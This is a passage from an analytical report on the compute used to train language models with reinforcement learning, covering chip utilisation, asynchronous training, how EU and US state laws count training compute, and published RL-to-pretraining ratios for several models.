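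Rollouts also differ in length. In the simplest arrangement, the training chips wait until the last rollout in the batch is finished, and then the generating chips wait for the update. Dzhulgakov says this always leaves half of the capacity idle, since coding sessions last five to ten minutes or more. The short rollouts finish first, so the generating chips work on fewer rollouts at once towards the end of a step, which makes the memory problem worse.

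Tools and environments cause further delays. Cursor gives each rollout a virtual machine with a full development environment. A cluster can start more than 500 of these machines per second, so starting one for each of the 8,192 rollouts in the example would take about 16 seconds. While a rollout waits for a test to finish, the chip can work on others, but the waiting rollout's KV cache still takes up memory. Differences in rollout length also create uneven work for the training chips, so Cursor regroups the rollouts before each step to balance the load.

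### How low is the utilisation?

Denain and Wu's estimates for Epoch AI assume ranges of 15–35% for pretraining and 5–20% or 1–10% for RL. Developers don't appear to have published measurements for a large RL run, but the number of chips they assign to each job gives a rough idea.

Dzhulgakov says the usual practice is to use one third of the chips for training and two thirds for generation. Training takes three times as many FLOP per token as generation and has half as many chips, so each training chip does six times as much arithmetic as each generating chip. If the training chips run at 30% utilization, the generating chips run at 5% and the average is 13%. That is in the middle of Epoch AI's higher range.

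Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, calls it a "myth" that RL must use more compute for generation than for training. He blames the imbalance on poorly optimised open-source software. If both jobs used the chips equally well, the developer would need only one generating chip for every three training chips. Fireworks sells better software for this, and neither Cassano nor Dzhulgakov gives the split Cursor reached, so the one-to-three ratio is a best case with little public evidence behind it.

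The split between training and generation greatly affects the number of chip-hours needed. The 10% in the worked example could be the average of 30% for training and 3.3% for generation, with three quarters of the chips generating. The table starts from this case and changes one thing at a time.

| Worked example with... | RL compute | Ratio in FLOP | Ratio in chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation at 3.3% (base) | 4.9e23 FLOP | 15% | 44% |
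| Generation at 5% | 4.9e23 FLOP | 15% | 33% |
| Generation at 30% | 4.9e23 FLOP | 15% | 15% |
| A pass through a reference model, at 30% | 6.1e23 FLOP | 18% | 48% |
| Half of the rollouts rejected and replaced | 6.1e23 FLOP | 18% | 77% |

The last two rows have the same number of FLOP, but rejected rollouts take far more chip time because all of the extra work is generation.

Numerical precision makes comparisons even harder. Cursor ran the experts in a 4-bit format on the forward pass, for fast generation, and in an 8-bit format on the backward pass. A GB200's FP4 peak is four times its BF16 peak, so generation that reaches 5% of the FP4 peak is at 20% of the BF16 peak.

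### Asynchronous RL and stale data

To avoid this waiting, developers keep both groups of chips working all the time. The generating chips keep starting new rollouts with the latest parameters they have, and the training chips compute an update as soon as enough rollouts have come in. In Cursor's system and in PipelineRL, the method Khatri and colleagues use, new parameters can arrive in the middle of a rollout, and the generating chips use them for the rest of it.

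The price is stale data. When a rollout reaches the training chips, an older version of the model has written at least part of it, and the update should apply to what the current model would do. Developers correct for this with a weight on each token:

weight = probability under the current model / probability under the model that wrote it.

If the older model gave a token a probability of 10% and the current one gives it 20%, the token counts double. Khatri and colleagues cap this weight so that a few tokens cannot dominate the update. Weighting corrects less well as the two versions of the model become more different, so they also make the training chips wait once they get a set number of steps ahead of the chips generating text. A limit of eight steps worked best for their 8-billion-parameter model.

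In one comparison, PipelineRL reached about the same final performance as an older asynchronous method that generates in large batches, but used less compute because its chips were idle less often. Dzhulgakov estimates that training on stale data loses perhaps a few percent, while the synchronous version loses half of the capacity. Both results come from fairly short rollouts. Each of Cursor's training steps takes 5 to 15 minutes, so a ten-minute session spans about two updates at most. An hour-long session would span 4 to 12, which could exceed the eight-step limit. Longer tasks will make it harder to keep all the chips busy with fresh data.

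Even without any delay, the generating and training chips get slightly different results, because their software adds numbers in different orders and so rounds them differently. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can send a token to another expert, and the update would then change an expert that had no part in the rollout. To prevent this, Cursor has the generating chips record which experts they used, and the training chips use the same ones. Software that always adds in the same order would remove the rounding difference, but Dzhulgakov says it can make the system two or three times slower. Cursor and Fireworks instead accepted a slowdown of a few percent to remove most of the difference.

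Cursor also trains on signals from its live users, and this training is still synchronous. Each request produces only one rollout, and the chips sit idle for long periods. Cassano gives this as a reason to do most of the RL on simulated sessions.

### Why RL can spread over several sites

In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate rollouts need a new copy of the parameters once per training step, and they send back the rollouts with some data about each token. They don't exchange gradients, which would have required about 13 terabits per second between two sites pretraining Llama 3.1 405B together.

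Cursor's model takes up about a terabyte and changes every 5 to 15 minutes. Sending a full copy in five minutes would need 28 gigabits per second, already a tiny fraction of what pretraining would need. An RL update leaves many parameters unchanged, so Cursor sends only the differences. Dzhulgakov says these might total about 50 gigabytes, a twentieth of the full model, while the technical report gives a figure of a few gigabytes. Sending even 50 gigabytes in five minutes takes only 1.3 gigabits per second, a ten-thousandth of what pretraining would need. The transfer usually takes under a minute, and the generating chips pause for about 30 seconds to swap the parameters, which takes up 3–10% of their time.

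Cursor did all its training in one cluster and generated rollouts in several others in the US and Europe. According to Cassano, large contiguous clusters are hard to find, and Cursor could borrow chips that normally serve its customers when usage was low. Dzhulgakov adds that rollouts can be generated on smaller groups of chips and on a mix of older and newer hardware. His point is about the network between groups, and chips that share one copy of the model still benefit from fast connections within a rack, as the NVL72 example shows.

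The separation also makes RL less fragile than pretraining. Cursor's training job often kept running through partial or even full outages of its generating clusters or environments, and the system saved unfinished rollouts so it could resume them.

For a developer with a 100,000-chip cluster, generating rollouts at other sites could matter as much as having a larger building. If the whole cluster were used for training, and the usual one-to-two split between training and rollout chips applied, another 200,000 chips could generate rollouts elsewhere. The developer would then be using 300,000 chips without needing a single site that large.

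It is much less clear that one RL run could keep so many chips busy. The model has to generate the tokens in each rollout one after another, so at 100 tokens per second, a 20,000-token rollout takes 200 seconds. If the 10,000 steps in the worked example also run one after another, the run lasts at least 23 days, however many chips the developer has. Its 540,000 chip-hours, spread over 23 days, would occupy fewer than 1,000 chips. With eight batches in progress at once, the run could finish in three days on about 8,000 chips. To use 100,000 chips, the developer would need many more rollouts per step, a much larger model or several runs in parallel.

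### The MLPerf benchmark for RL

In June, MLCommons (2026) added two tests to MLPerf Training in version 6.0, both for pretraining mixture-of-experts models. Version 6.1, from November, has the suite's first test of RL with tool-using agents. Participants train Qwen3.5-397B, a mixture-of-experts model, on coding tasks with GRPO, which compares rollouts within a group, as described above. The target accuracy is 69%, according to IT之家.

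| Submitted by | Chips | Time | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 256 GB200 | 22.78 min | 97 |
| Google | 640 TPU v7 | 18.02 min | 192 |
| NVIDIA | 1,024 Rubin | 10.44 min | 178 |

The GB200 time comes from a CoreWeave press release. The Rubin time may be unreliable, because NVIDIA gives it only in an AI-generated summary at the top of its post.

Google generated code and trained at the same time, and reports that the training chips waited for less than 3% of the run. This supports the case for asynchronous RL, but it doesn't measure utilisation, because a training chip that runs constantly at 10% of its peak speed is not waiting, and the figure excludes the generating chips. Google's run still took twice as many chip-hours as CoreWeave's, which may be partly because Google's model reached 76.5% accuracy, well above the target.

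Larger clusters help much less here than in pretraining. Hardwareluxx finds that both Rubin and GB300 gain far less from extra chips than on the DeepSeek-V3 test, and suspects that the job doesn't divide well or that communication between chips limits it. NVIDIA measured Rubin at 1.4 times the speed of a GB300 on this test with 64 chips, so if speed rose in proportion to chip count, four times as many Rubin chips should have finished at least 5.6 times as fast as CoreWeave's GB200s. In the table, they were only 2.2 times as fast, or 39% of the expected speedup. The two entries come from different companies with different networks, but on DeepSeek-V3 Rubin kept 97% of its efficiency over the same fourfold increase.

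Faster chips also help less with reinforcement learning. Rubin's advantage is 1.4-fold, compared with a twofold advantage measured on DeepSeek-V3 with 1,024 chips. Part of the reason is probably that a faster chip can't shorten the time a tool takes to run.

The benchmark may not be a good guide to runs like Cursor's, where a single training step takes 5 to 15 minutes. A test that ends within 23 minutes must have either much shorter steps or very few of them. If its rollouts are short, it would include less of the waiting that long coding sessions cause. However, start-up takes up a larger share of a short test than of a run lasting several weeks.

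## Which compute counts towards a model's total?

An RL run involves rollouts, graders and often other models, so two people can report very different totals for the same model depending on which of these they include. The usual definition of the final training run leaves out experiments and failed attempts, but it doesn't settle most questions about what to count in an RL run.

### Where to draw the line

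Rollouts are the easiest case to decide. The compute used to generate them should count, because the parameter updates depend on them. In the previous section's worked example, RL took 4.9e23 FLOP, a quarter of which went to generating text. Counting only the updates would understate this as 3.6e23 FLOP. Rejected rollouts should count too, because the developer had to generate them to find the useful ones.

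If the grading model is as large as the model it grades, reading the rollouts adds another 1.2e23 FLOP in the example. Training the grader may take far more, but a developer can use one grader for many models, and there is no obvious way to divide its training compute among them.

Synthetic data can take more compute to write than to learn from. Suppose a teacher with 200 billion active parameters writes 1 trillion tokens for a student with 20 billion. Writing takes 2 × 200 billion × 1 trillion = 4e23 FLOP, and training the student on the text takes 6 × 20 billion × 1 trillion = 1.2e23. If the developer keeps only a share k of the text,

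generation compute / training compute = teacher's active parameters / (3 × k × student's active parameters).

The ratio here is 3.3 if the developer keeps all the teacher's answers and 33 if it keeps one in ten. A small student model's total can therefore depend mostly on whether it includes the compute used to generate the teacher's answers.

With distillation, it is also unclear whether the student's total should include the teacher's training compute. Epoch AI raises this question in its article on GPT-5 and leaves it open. One difficulty is that the teacher and student may share pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, for example, got part of its reasoning ability from an R1 model, and the released R1 was post-trained from V3. If the R1 model that taught V3 had the same base, adding its whole total to V3's would count that pretraining twice.

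Merging models can lead to a similar counting error. Suppose a developer pretrains a base model with 8e25 FLOP, trains three specialists from it with 1e25 FLOP each, and averages their parameters into one model. The merged model took 1.1e26 FLOP to train. Adding up the specialists' full totals gives 2.7e26 FLOP, because it counts the base model's compute three times.

Whether to count discarded runs depends on what the total is for. If a developer finds a bug after 2e25 FLOP, starts again from scratch and completes a final run of 8e25 FLOP, then 8e25 is the better measure of the model, because the first run contributed nothing to it except what the developer learned. For the compute used by the whole project, the better measure is 1e26, which includes both runs.

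When a company trains several releases from one base, the compute a release adds differs from the compute accumulated in it. Suppose the first release adds 1e25 FLOP of RL to a base of 8e25, and the second continues from the first with another 2e25:

| | Compute added | Compute accumulated |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8e25 | 8e25 |
| First release | 1e25 | 9e25 |
| Second release | 2e25 | 1.1e26 |

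The added figures sum to 1.1e26 FLOP, which is what the developer actually used, but only the accumulated figures are comparable with other models' totals. The choice also changes the RL ratio for the second release, which is 38% counting all the RL behind it and 25% counting only the RL since the first release.

### How Epoch AI counts

Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to the fields in its model database, defines training compute as "pretrain + finetune". Epoch AI's *Estimation* says the total also includes the training compute of any pretrained model used as a component, while fine-tuning compute has a separate column. The total is therefore cumulative and should include RL.

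In practice, a model's total may leave out RL. The guide lists a base model for 709 of 3,731 models but gives fine-tuning compute for only 260. Where it can, Epoch AI counts operations from a model's size and training data, because a hardware estimate usually requires guessing utilisation. If a developer publishes its pretraining tokens but nothing about its RL rollouts, that count covers only pretraining. The guide calculates compute for its example, Llama 2 70B, from 2 trillion pretraining tokens (8.4e23 FLOP) and from pretraining chip-hours (7.7e23 FLOP), and neither figure includes post-training.

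Hardware estimates can instead overstate compute. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the typical utilisation of large training runs. Applying that range to chip-hours that include RL at 10% utilisation would make the RL part three to five times too large.

Epoch AI gives no total for some reasoning models. It lists OpenAI's o1 and o3 only as probably above 1e25 FLOP, based on their likely base models and OpenAI's resources. It doesn't infer their compute from benchmark scores, as it does for some other models, because reasoning models also use extra compute when they answer.

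When a company fine-tunes a published model, the training time column excludes the base model's training, but the compute column includes it. Dividing compute by time would therefore make the cluster look much faster than it was.

A March 2026 copy of the database on DataHub, a site that hosts datasets, has additional columns for post-training compute, the base model's compute, and the compute used to generate synthetic or distillation data. If these were filled in, readers could choose which compute to count towards a model's total. The column names alone don't show how many models have values in them.

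*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025) counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as a single model because they share a pretraining run. Using this rule, it projects about 30 notable models above 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A law that treats every release as a separate model would cover more models.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 1e25 FLOP. The provider, roughly the company that puts the model on the EU market, must then assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The provider can try to show that its model isn't among the most advanced, but it bears the burden of proof.

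Recital 111 of the Act extends the count to activities meant to improve the model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the details, with a general rule that providers should include "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

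| Use of compute | In the EU's cumulative total? |
|---|---|
| Generating RL rollouts | almost certainly, though the annex on compute doesn't name them |
| Running a grading model during RL | probably, under the general rule |
| Training a reward model | not required |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | not required |
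| Training a teacher for distillation | not required |
| Training models whose weights the developer merges | yes |
| Failed experiments and evaluations | not required |
| Recomputing intermediate results to save memory | not required |

In the Commission's example of discarded data, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. The compute used to generate all 100 counts, because the developer needed them to find the ten. The same seems to apply to rejected rollouts.

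Some of these distinctions are hard to justify technically. The compute used to train three specialist models counts if the developer averages their parameters, but apparently need not count if the developer trains the final model on examples they generate, even though training the specialists took the same compute. The guidelines may remove this difference for specialists with a common base, because they treat everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, but they don't specify how to add up the compute from parallel branches.

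Providers have to estimate the total before the large pretraining run begins, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. The estimate may be off by up to 30%, and an operation counts the same at any numerical precision. These details hardly matter for the largest developers, because in the base case 100,000 GB200-class chips reach the 1e25 FLOP threshold in about 32 hours.

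They matter more to a company that modifies someone else's model, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. The European Commission considers such a company the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original had systemic risk, the new provider also takes on the duties that apply to models with systemic risk.

Often the modifier won't know how much compute was used to train the original model. If it can't estimate the amount either, the limit becomes a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3e24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3e22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. For an original model trained with 8e25 FLOP, the ordinary limit is 2.7e25 FLOP, eight times the fallback limit. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were large enough to qualify and described the rule as mainly forward-looking.

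### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has a threshold ten times as high. It defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 1e26 integer or floating-point operations to train. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Most of the law's duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

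New York's RAISE Act has changed since the legislature passed it, so some descriptions of it are out of date. National Law Review's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) describes a threshold of 1e26 operations and compute costs above $100 million. A later National Law Review article adds that the law covers models made by "knowledge distillation", in which a developer uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment, S 8828, on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*, and enforcement starts on January 1, 2027.

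The definitions in the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* omit the cost condition and the distillation clause. A small model therefore no longer qualifies just because it was trained on a frontier model's output. The definitions keep the 1e26 threshold and explicitly include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026 and which takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*). The compute definition in the engrossed bill, which predates the governor's signature, matches New York's almost word for word (Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the enacted law likewise covers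 the original run and material modifications. Illinois's main addition is a yearly independent audit for large developers. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, would use the same threshold nationwide (Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act*).

The New York and Illinois definitions do not mention synthetic data, teachers, graders or merged models. "Computing for" reinforcement learning most naturally includes the rollouts, because RL requires them. It is much less clear whether text written by a teacher model is part of "the original training run". California's SB 53 at least lists related factors for consideration, including how hard it is to determine whether a model is covered and whether outsiders can verify the answer, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

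### One model under each definition

A hypothetical model was trained with 8e25 FLOP of pretraining and 3e25 FLOP of RL. A larger teacher model used another 1e25 FLOP to generate private synthetic data for the pretraining.

| Rule | What it counts | Total | Threshold | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | pretraining, RL and the teacher's writing | 1.2e26 | 1e25 | yes |
| EU, if the synthetic data were public | pretraining and RL | 1.1e26 | 1e25 | yes |
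| California, New York, Illinois | pretraining and RL | 1.1e26 | 1e26 | yes |
| The same three states, before RL | pretraining | 8e25 | 1e26 | no |
| Epoch AI's database, if the developer publishes nothing about RL | pretraining | 8e25 | 1e26 (no legal force) | no |

Generating the private synthetic data takes 1e25 FLOP, so if the teacher model finishes before pretraining, the model being trained crosses the EU threshold almost as soon as pretraining starts. If the data were public, the model would cross it an eighth of the way through pretraining. Under the three state laws, it becomes a frontier model only during RL, once that stage has used 2e25 FLOP. An outsider who estimated only pretraining compute would wrongly conclude that the state laws don't apply.

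If the developer releases the model halfway through RL, whether it crosses the state threshold depends on whether the compute used to generate the teacher's synthetic data counts. Pretraining and RL total 9.5e25 FLOP at that point, just under the threshold. Adding the synthetic data brings the total to 1.05e26, just over it. The developer would need legal advice on which total to use.

The result also changes if one company pretrains the model and another does the RL. In the EU, the second company becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Its 3e25 FLOP is more than a third of 8e25, so it qualifies. But if the original total includes compute for the private synthetic data, that total is 9e25, and 3e25 is exactly a third, which isn't enough. The two totals differ by far less than the permitted 30% error. If the second company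 can neither find out nor estimate the original total, the limit falls to 3.3e24 FLOP, and its 3e25 is well over that.

The state laws may not cover either company. The model has accumulated 1.1e26 FLOP, so it is a frontier model. But in New York's text, and in the copy of California's statute on Counsel Stack, a frontier developer is someone who "has used, or intends to use" at least the threshold amount to train the model. The first company used at most 9e25 FLOP and the second used 3e25, so on a literal reading neither is a frontier developer. The Illinois bill instead refers to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", which could cover the second company because those specifications include the original run.

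## How much reinforcement learning have developers used?

Published figures for reinforcement learning (RL) compute range from a fraction of a percent of pretraining compute to several times pretraining compute. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) reports 763 chip-hours of RL for a model that took more than 50,000 chip-hours to develop from an existing base. Cursor reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that post-training used more compute than pretraining. The Microsoft AI Team's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives the size of an RL cluster but not how long it ran.

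The table lists these and other cases by date. Several developers don't state a unit, and some count all post-training rather than RL alone. Where a developer published only part of a ratio, the table gives an estimate, explained below.

| Date | Model | RL relative to pretraining | Unit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% (all post-training) | chip-hours | statement, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
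| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.5–5.5% | chip-hours | DeepSeek's later statement of costs |
| June 2025 | MiniMax-M1 | below 7–16% | chip-hours | estimate from MiniMax's chips and training time |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | about 100% | not stated | xAI's chart |
| Late 2025 | Composer 1 | about 5% | not stated | estimate from Cursor's statement on Composer 1.5 |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | over 10% (all post-training) | "cost" | DeepSeek's statement |
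| February 2026 | Composer 1.5 | over 100% (all post-training) | not stated | statement, Cursor |
| May 2026 | Composer 2.5 | up to 570% | not stated | statement, Cursor |
| 2026 | MAI-Thinking-1 | not disclosed | none | cluster sizes only, *MAI-Thinking-1* |
| October 2026 | Gnani-Evon-v3.3 | 2.2%, or about 0.1% with the base model's pretraining | chip-hours | statement, Raj and colleagues; the second figure is an estimate |

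### DeepSeek and MiniMax

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* assumes a price of $2 per chip-hour, so V3's 5,000 chip-hours of post-training cost $10,000. Neither total includes the RL used to train R1, the model V3 learned from.

DeepSeek published R1's training costs in September 2025, with the *Nature* version of its R1 paper. The total was 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000. Of these hours, 101,000 went to R1-Zero, an experimental model trained by RL alone, 5,000 to creating fine-tuning data, and 41,000 to R1 itself. The total is 5.5% of the chip-hours used to pretrain V3, and R1's own training is 1.5%. The 5.5% figure is more informative because DeepSeek used R1-Zero's output to prepare R1's first training examples.

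The ratio is lower in FLOP because RL has lower utilisation. If utilisation is 5–20%, as Epoch AI assumes, 147,000 H800-hours deliver 2.6e22 to 1.0e23 FLOP, or about 1–3% of V3's pretraining compute.

DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that its post-training budget for DeepSeek-V3.2 was more than 10% of the pretraining cost. If the pretraining cost means V3's 2.664 million GPU-hours, post-training took more than 266,000, which is 53 times as many as V3's post-training and nearly twice as many as R1 and R1-Zero together. DeepSeek did not publish the hours behind this figure or divide them between RL and fine-tuning, so the 10% is a lower limit for post-training but not for RL.

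MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model from June 2025, is a similar case. MiniMax trained it with RL on 512 H800s for three weeks, which is about 258,000 chip-hours, and reported a rental cost of $534,700. The company didn't report chip-hours for pretraining, but before the RL it trained the existing base model on another 7.5 trillion tokens. With 45.9 billion active parameters, that stage took about 2.1e24 FLOP, or 1.7–3.9 million H800-hours at 15–35% utilisation. RL used 7–16% as many chip-hours as that stage, and the percentage would be lower if the original pretraining were included.

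### The Grok 4 chart

When xAI presented Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart with equal compute for RL and pretraining. Its written announcement described RL "at pretraining scale" on its cluster of 200,000 GPUs. This was the first public sign that a large developer had used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, but xAI didn't label the chart's units, so the bars could represent FLOP or chip time.

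The time between releases suggests that reinforcement learning is more likely to have matched pretraining in chip time than in FLOP. Suppose pretraining used 100,000 H100s for 90 days, or 2.7e26 FLOP at 35% utilisation. At 10% utilisation, reinforcement learning would have needed all 200,000 GPUs for 158 days to match that FLOP total, but only 45 days to match the chip time. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, less than five months before Grok 4, and had other uses for its chips.

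If the bars show chip time, Grok 4's RL took about 8e25 FLOP, or 29% of pretraining. That share could be anywhere from 14% to 133% given Epoch AI's utilisation ranges for the two stages, and the size of the pretraining run is also an assumption. Even so, 8e25 FLOP is at least several hundred times what DeepSeek used for R1, so the chart is evidence of a very large increase in RL compute whichever unit xAI used.

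### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor built Composer 1.5, released in February 2026, by scaling RL "20x further" on the same pretrained model as Composer 1. Its post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining. If post-training only just passed that level and was nearly all RL, Composer 1's RL a few months earlier used about 5% as much compute as pretraining. Cursor didn't name the base model or give a compute total. Matching pretraining takes much less compute with a small base model than with a large one, so we can't tell how much RL Cursor did from this comparison alone.

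Composer 2.5, from May 2026, is easier to check because it has the same base as Composer 2, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cursor puts 85% of the model's compute in "additional training and RL", which leaves 15% for the base. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and then continued with about 15 trillion more, a mixture of text and images, to make K2.5. With 32 billion active parameters,

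6 × 32 billion × 30.5 trillion ≈ 5.9e24 FLOP.

If the base is 15% of the total, the total is 3.9e25 FLOP, of which Cursor added 3.3e25. If Cursor counted only the first 15.5 trillion tokens as the base, it added about half as much, 1.7e25 FLOP.

The 85% has no stated unit, which makes a larger difference. If it refers to chip-hours and RL ran at a third of the pretraining utilisation, Cursor added 1.1e25 FLOP rather than 3.3e25. FLOP may be the more natural unit, because Cursor did not pretrain the base model and probably had to estimate the pretraining compute from published figures. But it could have converted that estimate into chip-hours.

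"Additional training" also includes more than RL. For the previous version, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes continued pretraining on mostly code, first with sequences of 32,000 tokens and then of 256,000, followed by a short round of supervised fine-tuning. The report gives no token count for this version of K2.5. The table shows how the ratio would change if continued pretraining counts as pretraining and used 10 trillion tokens, a generous assumption.

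| Unit of the 85% | Continued pretraining | RL compute | Total compute | RL ratio in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | none | 3.3e25 FLOP | 3.9e25 FLOP | 570% |
| FLOP | 10 trillion tokens | 3.1e25 | 3.9e25 | 400% |
| Chip-hours | none | 1.1e25 | 1.7e25 | 190% |
| Chip-hours | 10 trillion tokens | 1.0e25 | 1.8e25 | 130% |

RL exceeds pretraining in every row and would fall below it only near the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. For example, with pretraining at 35% and RL at 5%, the ratio in the third row drops to 81%.

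At 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, 3.3e25 FLOP of RL covers 130 trillion tokens, over four times as many as Moonshot used for the base model. If an average coding session has 100,000 tokens, that is 1.3 billion sessions. With 16 attempts at each task and no task used twice, as in Composer 2's training, Cursor would have needed about 80 million tasks. Under the chip-hour reading, it would still have needed 27 million.

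Good coding tasks are hard to produce in such numbers. The Microsoft AI Team began with 102 million pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) from GitHub. After filtering them, building a working environment for each and testing the results, it had about 266,000 usable tasks. Cursor may have generated far more tasks automatically, made more attempts at each one or used much longer sessions. Attention over long contexts, grading models and rejected rollouts would also account for some of the compute without adding training tokens. Cursor hasn't published enough to tell, so the 85% is better treated as evidence that RL used more compute than pretraining than as a measurement of how much more.

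The cost is less of a problem. At 10% utilisation, 3.3e25 FLOP takes 37 million chip-hours on GB200-class chips, or about $110 million at $3 per chip-hour. Cursor released Composer 2 on March 19 and Composer 2.5 on May 18. If it did all the additional training between those dates, it needed about 26,000 chips on the FLOP reading or 8,500 on the chip-hour reading.

Composer 2.5 is still a medium-sized model by total compute. Even 3.9e25 FLOP is about as much as Llama 3.1 405B used, and less than a tenth of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. But the additional training is well over the EU's one-third threshold for modified models.

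Cursor and SpaceXAI have since begun training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times as much total compute. Under the interpretations above, that is 1.7e26 to 3.9e26 FLOP. A million H100-equivalents, the figure Cursor gives for Colossus 2, could deliver this in 6 to 13 days at 35% utilisation, or about 21 to 45 days at 10%.

### Microsoft and Gnani.AI

Microsoft pretrained MAI-Thinking-1, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion active parameters, on 30 trillion tokens and then mid-trained it on another 3.55 trillion. Pretraining took about 6.3e24 FLOP. The run used 8,192 GB200s and lost 51 hours to failures and slowdowns. That was a tenth of its total time, so the run lasted about 510 hours, or 4.2 million chip-hours.

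The Microsoft AI Team reports a utilisation of about 20% of the BF16 peak, although it did part of the arithmetic in FP8. The base case for a GB200-class cluster is 35%. At 20%, 100,000 such chips would deliver 3.9e26 FLOP in 90 days instead of 6.8e26.

The largest RL job used 4,864 GB300s, of which 4,096 generated rollouts and 768 trained the model. That is more than five generating chips for every training chip, while Fireworks AI describes two to one as the usual split. The team did not publish how long the job ran, so the ratio can't be calculated, but the split of chips shows how much it would differ between the two units.

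The job would have matched pretraining in chip-hours after 36 days. If the training chips also ran at 20% and few rollouts were rejected, the 4,864 chips did about 5.1e17 FLOP/s. At that rate, they would have done 1.6e24 FLOP in 36 days, a quarter of the pretraining total. Matching pretraining in FLOP would have taken more than four and a half months.

The batch size gives another rough check. Each training step used up to 7,040 packed sequences, which combine short rollouts to fill the available length. If each held 128,000 tokens, the longest rollout allowed, a thousand steps would take

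1,000 × 7,040 × 128,000 × 8 × 35 billion ≈ 2.5e23 FLOP,

or 4% of pretraining. The team trained for "many thousands of steps", but began with rollouts of at most 8,000 tokens and raised the limit gradually. A single RL run of 5,000 steps would therefore have taken well under 20% of pretraining, before counting rejected rollouts and the extra attention that long contexts need.

Rejections are probably common. The software first makes 16 attempts at a problem and abandons it unless between 5% and 80% succeed. If the problem passes, the software generates a full set of 128 attempts, which the team may still discard if the problem proves too easy or too hard. The early test avoids a lot of generation, but even abandoned problems use chip time.

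A full count of the RL compute behind MAI-Thinking-1 would have to cover several runs. Microsoft trained three specialist models, one each for science and mathematics, coding with tools, and helpfulness and safety. It then fine-tuned a single model on their rollouts and finished with a short round of RL. The science run also spanned several base models. When a newer base was ready, the team fine-tuned it on reasoning from the earlier run and continued RL from there, so some of the RL took place on models that Microsoft never released. Dividing the last run's compute by the last base model's pretraining compute would leave that part out.

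Gnani.AI, an Indian company, published something much closer to a complete account for Gnani-Evon-v3.3, a model for English and Indian languages. It started from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has about 3 billion active parameters. Raj and colleagues list the chip-hours for each stage on H200s:

| Stage | H200-hours | Share of the listed training |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting the model to new vocabulary | 139 | 0.3% |
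| Continued pretraining, three stages | 35,112 | 66% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 17,205 | 32% |
| RL | 763 | 1.4% |

RL took 2.2% as many hours as the continued pretraining and vocabulary stage together. This counts only the released run, which stopped after 40 steps, and the figures exclude discarded runs, retries, two experimental branches and Nemotron's original pretraining. NVIDIA trained the base model on 25 trillion tokens, using about 5e23 FLOP, which would take about 640,000 H200-hours at the speed of Gnani.AI's largest stage. Including that pretraining lowers the RL ratio to about 0.1%.

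Gnani.AI used half as much compute for supervised fine-tuning as for pretraining. Its total post-training compute was 51% of its pretraining compute, over 20 times the ratio for RL alone, so treating post-training as RL would be misleading here. Post-training figures could also overstate RL for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Composer 1.5, whose developers don't report RL separately.

### The 2025 forecast

In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that RL compute for reasoning models was growing about tenfold every three to five months, in line with the increase from OpenAI's o1 to o3. He argued that RL could grow this fast only because it started from a small share of total training compute. At that rate, it would reach the scale of the largest training runs by 2026, after which it could grow no faster than training compute as a whole.

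The date depends on the starting share s and the two growth rates, as factors per year:

years until RL catches up = ln(1/s) / ln(RL growth / total growth).

For illustration, suppose RL was 1% of the compute in a frontier training run in May 2025 and total training compute grew 4.8 times a year. If RL compute grew tenfold every three months, it would catch up with the total after seven months, in December 2025. If it grew tenfold every five months, it would take 14 months, until July 2026. Starting at 0.1% instead of 1% would add only seven months at the slower rate, for a total of 21.

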